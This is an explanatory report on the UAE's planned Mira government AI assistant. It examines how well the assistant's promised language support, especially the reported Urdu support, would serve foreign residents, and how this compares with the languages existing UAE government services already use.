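# Language support for foreign residents in the UAE's Mira government assistant

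## What is Mira, and who would use it?

Mira is an AI assistant that the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled on 23 November 2026. Its name appears as ميرة or ميره in Arabic, and as Meera in some Pakistani reports. The government intends it to be a single point of access to federal services, such as renewing an identity card or residence permit. Users would explain what they need in a conversation on their phone, and Mira would carry out the transaction. The first services are due in March 2027.

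Most people in the UAE are foreign residents, who live there without citizenship and whom the press usually calls expatriates. The biggest groups come from South Asia. Foreign residents cannot avoid dealing with the government, because their right to stay expires unless someone renews their permit. Many of them cannot easily read Arabic, the official language, or English, the usual language of business. At the launch, officials said that people would be able to use their own languages with Mira. Pakistani media, including Ali (2026) in *UAE to launch Urdu-speaking AI assistant Meera for government services in March*, named Urdu as one of them.

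### What Mira would do

Agentic AI carries out a task in several steps, such as filling in an application and submitting it. An ordinary chatbot can tell a user which form to complete and what it costs, but the user still has to complete it. *UAE Government launches Mira Lab, invites public to test AI-powered services* (2026), a news item from TAG 91.1, a Dubai radio station with a Filipino audience, describes conventional assistants as mainly providing information and agentic systems as also coordinating processes on the user's behalf.

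According to the government, users would describe what they need in everyday words, without having to know what the service is called. Mira would then work out which public body is responsible, draw on information government entities already hold about the person, and prepare the documents and present them for the user. Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, reported these functions from the launch event. Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister of cabinet affairs, told the audience there that people would no longer have to remember which entity provides which service, or learn what each one requires.

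Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), a long Arabic report of the same event, describes a further stage before the transaction is complete, in which the data is reviewed and the request confirmed according to the requirements of each service. The Arabic wording leaves open how much of this checking the user would do and how much Mira would do. This matters for people who cannot read the underlying form, because confirmation is the last chance to notice a wrong date or employer, and they need to understand what they are confirming to catch such errors.

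Without Mira, a foreign resident whose residence permit is about to expire (or someone acting for them) has to know which authority handles the permit, find its website or app, and work out which documents to attach. If Mira works as officials describe, the resident would only have to write or say that the permit expires next month. Mira would find the existing permit and identity record, prepare the renewal, ask for anything missing, and submit it. This would remove most of the reading and writing, and the rest would take place in a conversation.

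All of this depends on agencies sharing their records. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes two policies that the Cabinet approved in April 2026, which prepared for this sharing. One makes digital records the official source of the government's core data. The other, which extends to local governments and the private sector, is based on collecting data once and using it securely across entities. The same text mentions UAE Pass, the national digital identity that people use to sign in to government services and sign documents, as part of the groundwork. Data sharing may help users who write little Arabic or English as much as translation does, because they do not have to understand the fields that the government can fill from its own records.

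Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, described Mira as a single interface, available around the clock on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. He gave five examples of possible users, which Al Bayan printed in full: a parent asking how a child is doing at a government school, a patient following up appointments and talking to a doctor, an investor renewing contracts, a pensioner asking about a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card. He did not mention employees who need a permit renewed, although they make up a very large share of the country's residents. The published list of first services includes residence permits, so the omission probably reflects the speech's audience more than the system's design.

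Reactions to Mira in the Emirati press were warm. Al Bayan's *«ميرة».. مساعد شخصي يعيد رسم مستقبل الخدمات الحكومية* (2026) quoted El Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, as saying that people should judge Mira by the time it saves, the number of steps it removes and the share of transactions that succeed at the first attempt. The first-attempt success rate would be especially informative if the government published it separately for each language, because misunderstandings would show up as failed first attempts. Saleh Al Hamouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, expected Mira to take on routine work while staff kept the complex decisions and exceptional cases. He thought the hardest part would be institutional and human before it was technical.

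### From the April plan to the March start

Mira is part of a larger programme, announced by Sheikh Mohammed in April 2026, to move 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. In the text published by Dubai Media Office, he described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Officials later made a narrower claim about Mira, saying that it would complete transactions. The launch coverage concerns filing applications, such as for a permit, rather than deciding whether to grant them.

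In the April announcement, Sheikh Mohammed also said that the government would assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the new technology and their speed in doing so. He put Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, in charge of a task force to carry out the plan. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, would oversee the work.

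Mira launched on 23 November at Expo City Dubai, before about 1,000 federal officials, following a further announcement in October on the direction of government services. Al Gergawi called it the first government assistant for all citizens and residents. Under the timetable officials gave at the launch, which has not changed since, a priority group of services covering residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare is due from March 2027. Further groups are to follow in phases until all federal services are available through Mira by the end of 2027.

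The Cabinet approved Mira two days later, on 25 November. According to the state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), it instructed every federal entity to connect its services to Mira within set deadlines and ordered the formation of executive teams to speed up the work. At the same meeting it adopted a strategy for agentic AI with several numerical targets:

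- agentic AI in support of 50% of government operations, services and procedures
- training for 80,000 federal employees
- at least 90% of agentic models and systems running inside secure government infrastructure
- a cut of at least 50% in the time that government operations take
- an improvement of 90% in the quality and accuracy of government outputs.

The last target has no stated baseline, so it is hard to tell what would meet it. None of the five targets is about language. The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform where federal entities are to build and run their agentic systems, with a single secure gateway for access to AI.

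The radio station TAG 91.1 translated Sheikh Mohammed's posts about the meeting in *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed directs task force to 'accelerate work' on AI assistant*. He wrote that users would speak to the government in their own language and spend their time on work "rather than paperwork".

The headline of Al Ittihad's Arabic report on the Cabinet decision, *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026), calls Mira the unified and *exclusive* platform for federal services, while English reports generally have only "unified". If the government does mean to close its other digital channels, Mira's languages would matter far more, because a person whom it understood badly would have fewer alternatives. Bakhit expected Mira to take pressure off the service centres, which implies that he expected them to stay open. The headline alone doesn't establish whether the government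 plans to close the other digital channels.

Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026) reported a workshop at Expo City on 30 November to prepare government entities for the launch. On 8 December the government announced Mira Lab, a public trial at the GITEX Global 2026 technology fair in Dubai, where 27 federal entities let visitors try services and give feedback. Ata (2026), in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services*, listed services ranging from traffic fines and medical appointments to permits for importing protected animals. Two exhibitors matter most to foreign residents. The Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP) demonstrated renewals of residence permits and the Emirates ID, the identity card that citizens and foreign residents must hold. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MOHRE),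 which handles work permits and employment contracts, demonstrated issuing and renewing contracts.

Mira Lab, held at a technology fair, gave the public a first chance to use the assistant, and bin Taliah said the feedback would show how efficient and easy to use the services were. But people who attend such fairs mostly work in business or technology and are mostly comfortable in English. Good feedback from them would be little evidence that the assistant works for people whose main obstacle is language, such as a building worker who reads only Bengali and needs to renew a permit.

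The programme's two deadlines also apply to different things. All federal services are to be available through Mira by the end of 2027, yet the wider plan calls for agentic AI in only half of government by the spring of 2028. Both targets could be met if Mira takes requests for some services that staff still process in the old way. In that case, a user could make a request in Urdu in a few minutes but wait as long as before for the answer.

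### The population Mira would serve

The Federal Competitiveness and Statistics Centre, the national statistics office, put the UAE's population at about 11.3 million for 2024, nearly 6% more than the year before. At that growth rate, a two-year-old figure is only a rough guide to the current population.

The number of foreigners among these people is less certain than the percentages in the press suggest. The last full federal census, in 2005, counted about 4.1 million people, a fifth of them citizens. The statistics office then estimated a 2010 population of 8.3 million, with fewer than a million citizens, which made the foreign share about 88%. That estimate is still the usual source for the claim that nine in ten residents are foreign. The United Nations estimated a similar share for 2020, with 8.7 million migrants. Its 2024 revision was lower, at about 8.2 million, which would be nearer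 to three-quarters of the population. These figures support little more precision than a range of eight to ten million foreign residents.

There is no regular official count of residents by nationality. The available figures come from the UN, which models them from incomplete data, and from embassies and consulates, which rely on their own registrations and impressions. The table gives rounded UN estimates for 2020 and the main languages each group speaks.

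| Nationality | UN estimate for 2020 | Main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 3.5 million | Malayalam, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Punjabi, Urdu |
| Bangladeshi | 1.1 million | Bengali, with Chittagonian and Sylheti |
| Pakistani | 1 million | Punjabi, Pashto, Urdu, Sindhi, Saraiki |
| Egyptian | 0.9 million | Arabic |
| Filipino | 0.6 million | Filipino (Tagalog), Cebuano, Ilocano, English |

Diplomats tend to give higher numbers than the UN. Indian officials spoke of about 4.3 million Indians in the UAE in 2025, and Pakistani diplomats in the early 2020s commonly put their community at around 1.7 million. Philippine officials have often used a figure of about 700,000. Population growth since 2020 explains part of the difference, but the Pakistani figure is some 70% above the UN's, so the counting methods must differ too. No one has published the data that would reconcile the two. The ranking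 of the groups is more certain than their sizes. Indians are the largest group by a wide margin, followed by Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. Nepalis and Sri Lankans together number several hundred thousand, and there are sizeable communities from Ethiopia, Uganda and other African countries, with many people in domestic work.

An Arabic service already suits a substantial group of foreign residents, including the Egyptians in the table as well as Syrians, Jordanians and Sudanese.

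### Why nationality is a poor guide to language

Adding Hindi and Urdu to Mira would not serve every Indian and Pakistani resident, because not all Indians speak Hindi and not all Pakistanis speak Urdu.

About 44% of people in India's 2011 census gave Hindi as their mother tongue, and migration to the Gulf has long drawn on parts of the country where hardly anyone does. The best-known is Kerala, a state in the far south-west. Its language, Malayalam, belongs to the Dravidian family, like Tamil and Telugu, and is not related to Hindi. The Kerala Migration Survey, a household survey, estimated that about 830,000 people from Kerala were living in the UAE in 2018. That is roughly a quarter of the UN's 2020 total for Indians in the country, though the two sources use different methods. Some people from Kerala may have learned Hindi at school or from roommates in workers' housing, but others may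 know only a few words, and a service in Hindi would be hardly more use to them than one in English.

Urdu is Pakistan's national language and a main language of schooling, but only about 9% of people reported it as their mother tongue in the 2023 census, compared with about 37% for Punjabi and 18% for Pashto. Pashto is the main language of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a north-western province that sends many workers to the Gulf. Most Pakistanis who have been to school can manage in Urdu, and Punjabi speakers who can write usually do so in Urdu. Urdu support would therefore reach many more people than the 9% figure implies. The people it missed would likely be those with the least schooling, who are also the least able to use English instead.

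Urdu and Hindi speakers can understand each other in everyday conversation, and their shared spoken language serves as a common tongue among South Asians across the Gulf. In writing, however, Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Their formal vocabularies also differ, which matters for words like "guarantor" or "cancellation". An assistant that could hold a spoken conversation in Urdu would therefore be of some use to many Indians, but one that only displayed Urdu text would be of use to very few of them.

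Similar differences exist within the other groups. Many Bangladeshis in the Gulf come from the Chittagong region. They learn standard Bengali at school, but other Bengali speakers find their regional speech hard to follow. The Philippines has well over a hundred languages, but English is an official language and schools teach in it, so on average Filipinos can use an English service more easily than most South Asian labourers.

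### Literacy, Arabic and English

In the early 2020s, UNESCO, the UN's education agency, reported an adult literacy rate of about 98% in the UAE. This doesn't mean that nearly all adults there can read government forms. Literacy statistics of this kind normally record whether a person can read and write a simple statement in at least one language, and they often rely on one household member to answer for the others. A man who reads Malayalam fluently but no Arabic or English is rightly counted as literate, but he can't read a form written in Arabic or English.

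Literacy rates in the countries of origin suggest that weak reading is more common among manual workers than the 98% figure would imply. About 61% of people aged ten and over were literate in Pakistan's 2023 census, and around 75% were in Bangladesh's 2022 census. But migrants are mostly male and younger than their compatriots on average, and in South Asia men and younger people are more likely to be literate. The literacy rate among these workers in the UAE is therefore probably higher than in their home countries.

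Indian law generally requires citizens who have not completed ten years of schooling to get official clearance before taking a job in certain countries, including the UAE. The rule exists because the Indian government regards these workers as easier to exploit. It suggests that more than a few of them go, since it would otherwise have little purpose. But it doesn't show how well they read, because a person with eight years of schooling may read Tamil perfectly well.

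There is even less evidence for Arabic and English. Official population figures do not break residents down by mother tongue or by how well they know either language, so the common claim that many manual and domestic workers read neither is a reasonable inference from schooling and origin, not a measurement. Some of these workers speak Gulf Pidgin Arabic, a simplified form of Arabic that Asian workers and their Arab employers use with each other. Linguists have documented it since at least 1990, when Jack Smart published a first study of it. It has a small vocabulary and lacks most of the verb endings of ordinary Arabic. It is good enough for buying vegetables or taking instructions on a building site, but it has no written standard, and knowing it does not enable anyone to read an official notice.

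Domestic workers may vary the most in how well they could use Mira. A Filipino nanny will often have finished secondary school and be able to read a contract in English. An Ethiopian housekeeper may speak Amharic or Oromo, have had only a few years of school, and have learned Arabic by ear at work. She might be able to tell Mira in spoken Arabic that her permit is about to expire, but be unable to read the reply.

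## Which languages has Mira been promised in, and how firm is the report of Urdu?

No official list of Mira's languages has been found. Launch coverage in English includes a general promise that people will be able to use their own languages. Two outlets named languages besides Arabic and English. Ali, writing for the Pakistan Times website, named Urdu, and TAG 91.1, the radio station with a Filipino audience, named Tagalog. Neither gave a source. The claim about Urdu may well prove true, but the only support found for it is one very short article.

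### "Own language" in English and in Arabic

The clearest version of the promise is in Saseendran's report for Gulf News on the day of the launch. Under the subheading "Breaking language barriers", Saseendran wrote that customers would communicate with the government "in their own languages" and explain what they need in their "preferred language". The plural and the mention of barriers leave little doubt that this means foreign languages. However, the passage quotes no official. It follows a summary of bin Taliah's presentation, so Saseendran was probably condensing something bin Taliah or another speaker said, but may have read too much into a vaguer remark.

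The prime minister's own words were vaguer. In his Arabic post about the launch, which the Emirati news site 24.ae reproduced in *الإمارات تطلق "ميرة"* (2026), Sheikh Mohammed wrote that a user would be able to talk to the assistant بلغته البسيطة, literally "in his simple language". This most naturally means plain speech, as opposed to the vocabulary of official forms. The article's opening sentence used the phrase "natural language", which in computing means ordinary human language rather than code or fixed commands, and doesn't imply more than one language either. Among the people Al Bayan interviewed that day, Bakhit, the media professor, similarly spoke of users asking in their "everyday" language, and Al Hamouri, the adviser at the school of government, of their "usual" language.

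Plain speech would help Arabic speakers. Ministries write in formal Arabic, which differs in grammar and vocabulary from the dialects people speak at home, and someone who grew up with Egyptian or Emirati Arabic may struggle with an official letter. An assistant that accepted requests in dialect would fit all four of these Arabic phrases without supporting Urdu. It would also follow precedent, since the government launched its earlier chatbot, U-Ask, in Arabic and English only, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE launches AI-powered chatbot platform 'U-Ask'*.

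Still, the multilingual reading is more likely. Sheikh Mohammed said Mira was for every citizen, resident and visitor, and a large share of residents and visitors speak no Arabic. TAG 91.1 also understood the launch as Saseendran did. About an hour after the Gulf News report, the station's *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services* said Mira would communicate in "a host of languages, including English, Arabic and Tagalog". The two reports differ so much in wording and choice of detail that one is unlikely to be a copy of the other, so something at the event apparently gave both newsrooms the impression that Mira would support many languages.

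### Where the report of Urdu comes from

Ali's short article appeared early on 24 November, Pakistani time. It mentions Urdu in the headline, in a summary point and in the text. Ali attributed the March 2027 start, parents' access to school records and patients' contact with doctors to officials, but not the statements about Urdu. This may be an accident of drafting in such a short text, but it means Ali did not report that an official promised Urdu.

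Some of Ali's material can be traced to Sheikh Mohammed's post, which includes the examples of the parent and the patient. Ali also listed work permits among the services, but the post mentions neither work permits nor Urdu. The launch presentations did cover work permits, since TAG 91.1 reported that Mira would help business owners with them and with employees' contracts. So Ali, or whoever wrote the text that Ali worked from, probably had some account of the presentations as well as the post. The mention of Urdu could also have come from the presentations, perhaps from a slide or a demonstration. It is just as possible that the source referred to several languages without naming them and that someone added Urdu for Pakistani readers.

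A second Pakistani report makes an official statement about Urdu look less likely. Express News (2026) published its account of the launch, in Urdu, about twenty minutes before Ali's article. The account is longer than Ali's and credits a foreign news agency. It covers Al Gergawi's description of Mira, the first group of services, the target for the end of 2027 and the preparation of documents, but does not mention language. An editor writing in Urdu would have had good reason to keep a line about Mira speaking Urdu, so the agency's text probably contained none. The omission is weaker evidence about what people in the hall may have seen, because an agency could easily have left out a short demonstration.

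Ali and TAG 91.1 each named the language of their own audience, and neither named the other's. The organisers may have shown or listed a dozen languages, in which case each newsroom would have picked the one its audience cared about, and both reports would be correct. Or officials may have said only that people could use their own language, and each newsroom filled in the obvious example. A Malayalam report in the Kerala newspaper Madhyamam, *UAE to Launch 'Mira' AI Assistant for Government Services in March 2027* (2026), slightly supports the second explanation. Its summary says customers will be able to communicate "in their own language" and doesn't name Malayalam, but it is only one sentence long, and its readers would have thought of Malayalam anyway.

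The public trial in December could have settled the matter, since any visitor to Mira Lab could have tried a request in Urdu. A recording of one visitor renewing a permit in Urdu would be better evidence than all the launch coverage. Ata and TAG 91.1 both listed many of the services on show at the trial, but neither mentioned which languages visitors could use or included an account from anyone who had tried the assistant. Both reports stay close to the government's announcement, so they probably left out the languages because the announcement did. The omission is not evidence that Mira worked only in Arabic and English.

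Mira seems likely to cope with at least some Urdu even if the government hasn't promised to support it. Today's general-purpose language models can handle Urdu, and an assistant built on one would probably accept typed Urdu unless its developers prevented it. A government commitment would still matter a lot to users, because someone would then have to test the Urdu version before each new service opens and fix it when it fails. Press reports of the Cabinet's decision on Mira mention no such commitment, and there is no good evidence yet that the government has made one.

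### What "supports Urdu" could mean

Even if Ali's report is accurate, "supports" Urdu could describe very different services. The table separates four levels of support, but an assistant could add them in a different order or offer only one.

| Level of support | What an Urdu speaker would get | Public evidence for Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Menus in Urdu | Buttons, headings and standard notices in Urdu | None |
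| Understanding Urdu | The ability to make a request in typed or spoken Urdu | Saseendran reports "preferred language" in general; only Ali names Urdu |
| Replying in Urdu | Questions, explanations and confirmations in Urdu | TAG 91.1 reports that Mira will "communicate" in many languages; only Ali names Urdu |
| Documents in Urdu | Forms, contracts or decisions issued in Urdu | None |

Menus are the easiest level to provide because they need no AI, only text that a translator can prepare once and a second person can check. But they help only people who can read Urdu and already know which service to choose. A conversational assistant needs fewer menus than a website, but it still needs some fixed text, such as a request for consent. Users might also have to sign in with UAE Pass or pay a fee on screens that belong to other systems, and adding Urdu to Mira would not by itself add it to those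 screens.

A system that reads Urdu in its own script may do worse with Roman Urdu, which is typed in Latin letters without a fixed spelling and is common in phone messages. Recognising spoken Urdu is a separate task. The launch reports do not distinguish between these abilities. Sheikh Mohammed wrote that users would "talk" to the assistant, which could mean speaking or typing. An assistant that accepted only typed Urdu would be a small improvement on an English form for a driver from Peshawar who speaks Urdu as a second language and reads it slowly.

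The language of Mira's replies matters most when the assistant is about to act. If the same driver asks in Urdu for a permit renewal and Mira understands him but displays the details for confirmation in English, he can start the transaction but can't check it. TAG 91.1's word "communicate" suggests a two-way conversation, as does Saseendran's account of Mira guiding the user through the process. Neither reported whether Mira would read its answers aloud, which someone who cannot read would need.

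Mira does not control the language of a contract or decision, because the ministry issues it under its own rules. Saseendran reported that Mira would prepare and present the necessary documents, and Sheikh Mohammed wrote that it would supply users with their official papers, but neither mentioned the language of those papers. It is safest to assume they will stay in the languages the issuing bodies already use. Mira might explain an employment contract in Urdu, which would be valuable, but the worker would still be agreeing to the contract itself. If Mira described the notice period wrongly, he would have no Urdu contract to check it against.

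The public record therefore supports a general promise that Mira will understand users' own languages and reply in them, which covers two of the four levels. For Urdu, both depend on Ali's article. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the UAE will issue permits, contracts or decisions in Urdu, although a reader could easily take the headline "Urdu-speaking AI assistant" to mean that the whole process will be in Urdu.

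### Mira, Meera and the other spellings

Mira and Meera are the same assistant. The first vowel is long in Arabic, and English writers can show it with "i" or "ee". "Meera" is a familiar spelling of a woman's name in South Asia, which probably explains why Ali used it. Saseendran wrote the name in lowercase, as "mira".

The Arabic spelling varies as well. Sheikh Mohammed wrote ميرة in his launch post, while the government's media account wrote ميره when it announced Mira Lab. Sky News Arabia also used ميره in *الإمارات تعتمد الشكل الجديد للخدمات الحكومية* (2026) and added the English label "UAE Government concierge agent". The two spellings sound the same and differ only in the two dots over the last letter, which many people leave out. In Urdu, Express News wrote میرا, which also spells the everyday word for "my", so searching Urdu news for the name alone will return mostly irrelevant pages.

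An older Dubai project can also be confused with Mira. In July 2025 Digital Dubai, a city government body, introduced an AI-generated girl in Emirati dress, the first member of a virtual family meant to promote the city's digital services. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches first AI-powered ‘Emirati Family’* says the character invited the public to choose her name from "Dubai", "Mira" and "Latifa". Digital Dubai wanted the family to appeal to people of all nationalities and languages. But this publicity project for one emirate has no known connection with the federal assistant, so statements about its languages are not evidence about Mira's.

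## Which languages do UAE government services use today?

UAE government bodies already inform and answer people in many languages, but people still make most applications in Arabic or English. MOHRE's phone staff speak about 20 languages, and its compulsory orientation for workers is available in 17. Application websites, forms and chat services seldom offer languages other than Arabic and English, although some offer Urdu. Mira's main addition would therefore be to let people make and complete a request in their own language.

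### Arabic, English and the law

Article 7 of the constitution makes Arabic the official language and mentions no other (UAE Legislation, *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*). English is the government's second working language by habit and convenience, and ministries generally publish in both. No single law governs the use of Arabic, according to The National's *UAE's new Arabic language law to boost cultural belonging, official says* (2026). Separate laws require it in settings such as the courts and employment documents.

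Article 66 of the labour law, published in English by MOHRE as *Federal Decree Law No. 33 of 2021*, sets the language rules for private-sector employment. All records and forms under the law must be in Arabic. Employers must also write contracts and instructions in Arabic, and add a version in a language the worker understands if the worker does not speak Arabic. The two texts should match, but if they differ, the Arabic prevails. Arabic also prevails for laws and judgments, according to Miller Rankin and Lord Hill's *The United Arab Emirates*, a chapter for construction lawyers.

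Suppose the Arabic text of a contract gives a notice period of 60 days and the Urdu text gives 30. Both are legal, since the law allows anything from 30 to 90 days. A worker who trusts the Urdu text and leaves after 30 days has broken the contract, and under Article 43 he could owe his employer a month's wages. He might have a complaint about the faulty translation, but he would be in the weaker position. An explanation by Mira would presumably carry even less legal weight than the Urdu text, because it would not be part of the contract.

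Under Article 66, the record of a work permit request has to be in Arabic, whatever language the person uses to make it. To accept requests in Urdu, Mira would therefore also have to translate them into correct Arabic.

The government is preparing its first law dedicated to Arabic. The Ministry of Culture presented the plan to the Federal National Council, the country's advisory parliament, in April, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE to introduce Arabic Language Law by 2027 to protect identity* (2026). Arab News' *UAE plans new Arabic language law* reported that private organisations would have to employ Arabic speakers in customer service and in roles that deal with the government. In September, *12 مقترحاً حكومياً لتعزيز اللغة العربية في المجتمع* (Bayoumi, 2026) described a council committee's report with 12 government proposals for strengthening Arabic in fields including employment and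 AI.

None of this would forbid an assistant that speaks Urdu. Shatha Al Mulla, the Ministry of Culture official who described the law to The National, said the law would not replace English and the country meant to stay multilingual. But she also said the law would need machine translation, speech recognition and other AI built for Arabic. Arabic will probably take priority if money or testing time runs short.

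### Websites and the U-Ask chatbot

The government writes its main portal, u.ae, in Arabic and English. For other languages, the UAE Government's *About this platform* directs readers to the Google Translate button at the top of the page. MOHRE also offers automatic translation on its website but warns that it does not guarantee the translation's accuracy. ICP accepts no responsibility for errors in the translated text, according to a notice on its *ICA sustainability efforts* page.

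In December 2026, the translation options on ICP's home page were German, Portuguese, French, Russian and Chinese. These suit tourists and investors better than they suit most foreign residents, because none is a South Asian language. Phone browsers can translate web pages, so the omission may matter little in practice. However, attached documents often stay in the original language, and a form with Urdu labels may still require answers in English or Arabic.

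U-Ask, the portal's question-answering chatbot, is more conversational. The government developed it with Microsoft and the consultancy PwC Middle East. When U-Ask launched, Khaleej Times reported that it would explain what each service required and link directly to applications. According to the UAE Government's description of July 2026, U-Ask still communicates in Arabic and English but can translate its responses into more than 30 languages.

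Translated replies help people who can write a question in English but would rather read the answer in Bengali, and are much less useful to people who can't write the question. For example, a Bangladeshi worker might want to know how long he may stay in the country after his employer cancels his permit, but manage to write only "cancel visa how many day". U-Ask might reply with the number of days a cancellation takes. Even if the Bengali translation were perfect, it would answer a different question, and he might not notice. To ask again, he would have to use English. If U-Ask then gave him a link to the right service, that page would also be in Arabic and English.

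Because U-Ask uses large language models, it may also interpret a question typed in Bengali correctly, but a user cannot know this in advance.

### Phone lines and apps

Government services offer the most languages by phone. MOHRE's *Effective Complaints System* counted 22 languages at the ministry's call centre in July 2026, with Arabic, English and Urdu as the main ones. The ministry's contact page lists 20. Persian and Balochi appear only on the first list, and Sinhala and Luganda only on the second, so the languages available probably depend on who is working there at the time. The automatic reply system offers only the three main languages, so a caller who speaks only Nepali may need help with the recorded menu before reaching someone who speaks Nepali.

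Urdu has been on federal phone lines for more than a decade. The Emirates Identity Authority, which later became part of ICP, added Urdu to its recorded menu in March 2014, according to Emirates 24|7's *Emirates ID adds Urdu to call centre IVR*. The authority's staff spoke 16 languages at the time.

MOHRE recorded about 1.9 million phone communications in the third quarter of 2026, against some 350,000 contacts by email, chat and WhatsApp. More than half of workers' complaints also came through the call centre rather than the app or website. Language may be one reason people phone, since the WhatsApp service offered only English and Arabic when it began, according to MOHRE's *Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation Launches WhatsApp Account for Customer Support* (2022). But workers who haven't been paid might well prefer to speak to someone whatever the language. A breakdown of calls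 by language would help separate the two explanations and would show which languages Mira needs most.

In December 2025, MOHRE was testing its own AI system for automated chat replies, trained on scenarios covering about 2,000 common questions (MOHRE, 2025). MOHRE did not announce which languages the system would cover.

Some apps support languages other than Arabic and English. Apple's App Store lists MOHRE's app in English, Arabic, French and Urdu. Workers can use it to view their contract and complain about unpaid salary, and employers can use it to pay for work permits. An Urdu speaker may therefore be able to file a salary complaint in Urdu, although an app listed in Urdu may still have untranslated screens. The Ministry of Interior's app was available in 16 languages, including Urdu, Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog, according to Abu Dhabi Police's *MoI Makes its UAE MOI Smartphone Application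 Available in 16 Languages* (2021). The announcement is dated June 2021 but mentions versions for BlackBerry and Windows phones, so the text may be older, and it is weak evidence of what the app offers now.

In 2019 the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department also added Hindi to Arabic and English as a language for claim forms in labour cases. Some UAE services therefore already let people do official business in a South Asian language, but Mira would cover far more services than any of them.

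The difference between the languages residents can ask questions in and those they can apply in is clearest at Dubai's residency directorate, which handles residence permits in that emirate. *GDRFA Dubai launches new call centre service to help kids* (Saseendran, early 2024) reported that its phone staff could take calls in Arabic, English, Urdu or Hindi, Tagalog, Farsi, Russian and Malayalam. The directorate's video service, designed mainly for completing transactions, was available only in Arabic and English. A Malayalam speaker could therefore ask by phone what a renewal required, but had to use Arabic or English to complete it by video. Aletihad described Arabic and English as the directorate's two primary languages and said the availability of the others depended on its employees, who came from nine countries.

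### Job offers and contracts in a third language

Employment contracts are the most important official documents that a foreign worker can already receive in a South Asian language. In 2015 the labour ministry, as MOHRE was then called, announced that employers would have to provide offers and contracts in the recruit's native language, Emirates 24|7 reported. In practice, the ministry approved only nine languages that could accompany Arabic and English: Bengali, Chinese, Dari, Hindi, Malayalam, Nepali, Sinhala, Tamil and Urdu. The UAE Government's *Expatriates' employment in the private sector* dates the approval to January 2016. An official explained in Gulf News' *Job contracts to be offered in 11 languages* that the ministry chose the languages by how many workers used them.

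The same nine languages were still in force in August 2026, according to UAE Government's *Expatriates' employment in private sector*, but the guidance is inconsistent about whether workers have to ask for a third language. In one place it requires employers to provide the job offer in Arabic, English and a third language that the worker understands. In another it says the third language is added at the worker's request. The difference matters a lot for a recruit in Lahore who receives the offer through an agency, because he may not know he can ask, or may not want to seem difficult before he has the job. The labour law supports the first version, because Article 66 puts the duty on the employer. However, an employer could argue that English is enough for a worker who understands some of it.

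Employers must also make sure that workers have read and understood the offer before they sign the contract. Giving the ministry false information can bring a fine of up to AED 20,000. Workers in the top three skill levels must sign the offer, while those in levels four and five may give a fingerprint. A worker who gives a fingerprint because he cannot write will get little even from an Urdu text unless someone reads it to him.

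The third-language rule covers job offers, contracts and their annexes, but not permits. A Pakistani worker whose employer followed the rule should therefore have an Urdu version of his contract, which he could compare with what Mira told him.

MOHRE covers a somewhat different set of languages in Tawjeeh, its orientation programme on labour law and local customs. MOHRE (2022) put a 20-minute video version in its app in 16 languages, and the ministry has since added German to the programme. Workers completed the programme more than nine million times in 2025. The table compares four of the ministry's services across some of the main languages foreign workers speak.

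| Language | Call centre staff | Orientation | Contract | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam, Nepali | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sinhala | On one of two lists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pashto, Tagalog | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Punjabi, Telugu, Amharic | Yes | No | No | No |

Urdu is the only one of these languages that all four services support. Starting Mira with Urdu alone would add support for the group that MOHRE already serves best after Arabic and English speakers. Telugu or Amharic speakers, who have little beyond the phone line, would gain more from having their language added. The contract list also leaves out Pashto, which is awkward because the Pakistanis least comfortable in Urdu often speak it. Dari, the Afghan form of Persian, is on the list but is a different language from Pashto.

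### Saeed, Dubai's virtual spokesperson

In June 2026, Dubai Municipality introduced Saeed, an AI-generated spokesperson. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Municipality creates "Saeed," Its First AI Virtual Spokesperson* describes Saeed as speaking Arabic and able to communicate in other languages, including English, Urdu and Chinese. Saeed mainly presents news, campaigns and new facilities in videos, on social media and at events.

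This is almost entirely one-way communication. The municipality chooses the message and can check the Urdu version before anyone hears it, whereas an assistant that takes requests has to understand whatever a user says. Saeed is also meant to answer frequently asked questions, and the municipality plans to have it handle enquiries at its Hayakom customer service centres, which would be a better test of its Urdu. Even then, it would be answering questions about municipal services, and the announcement includes no plan for it to file applications. Still, a UAE public body chose to include Urdu in an AI product five months before Mira launched, which makes the report of Urdu support in Mira a little more plausible.

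### Who fills the gap now

Most foreign residents who can't use the official forms get somebody else to fill them in. Typing centres, which are often small private offices, do this as a business. Their staff enter a customer's details into government systems, scan the documents and submit the application. The centres began when Arabic forms were typed, hence the name. The government treats them as part of its normal service network, and the official description of the portal lists them beside banks and kiosks. Many of the staff are South Asian, so a customer can often explain the problem in Malayalam, Hindi or Urdu.

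The extra cost of using a typing centre can be modest. In the early 2020s, official fee lists for the Emirates ID gave a service charge of AED 70 through a typing centre and AED 40 through the authority's online form. The extra AED 30 for help from someone who knows the form is small compared with the cost of renewing a residence permit, which one reviewer of ICP's app put at over AED 1,000, including the medical test. Centres may charge more for other work, and customers also spend time travelling and waiting.

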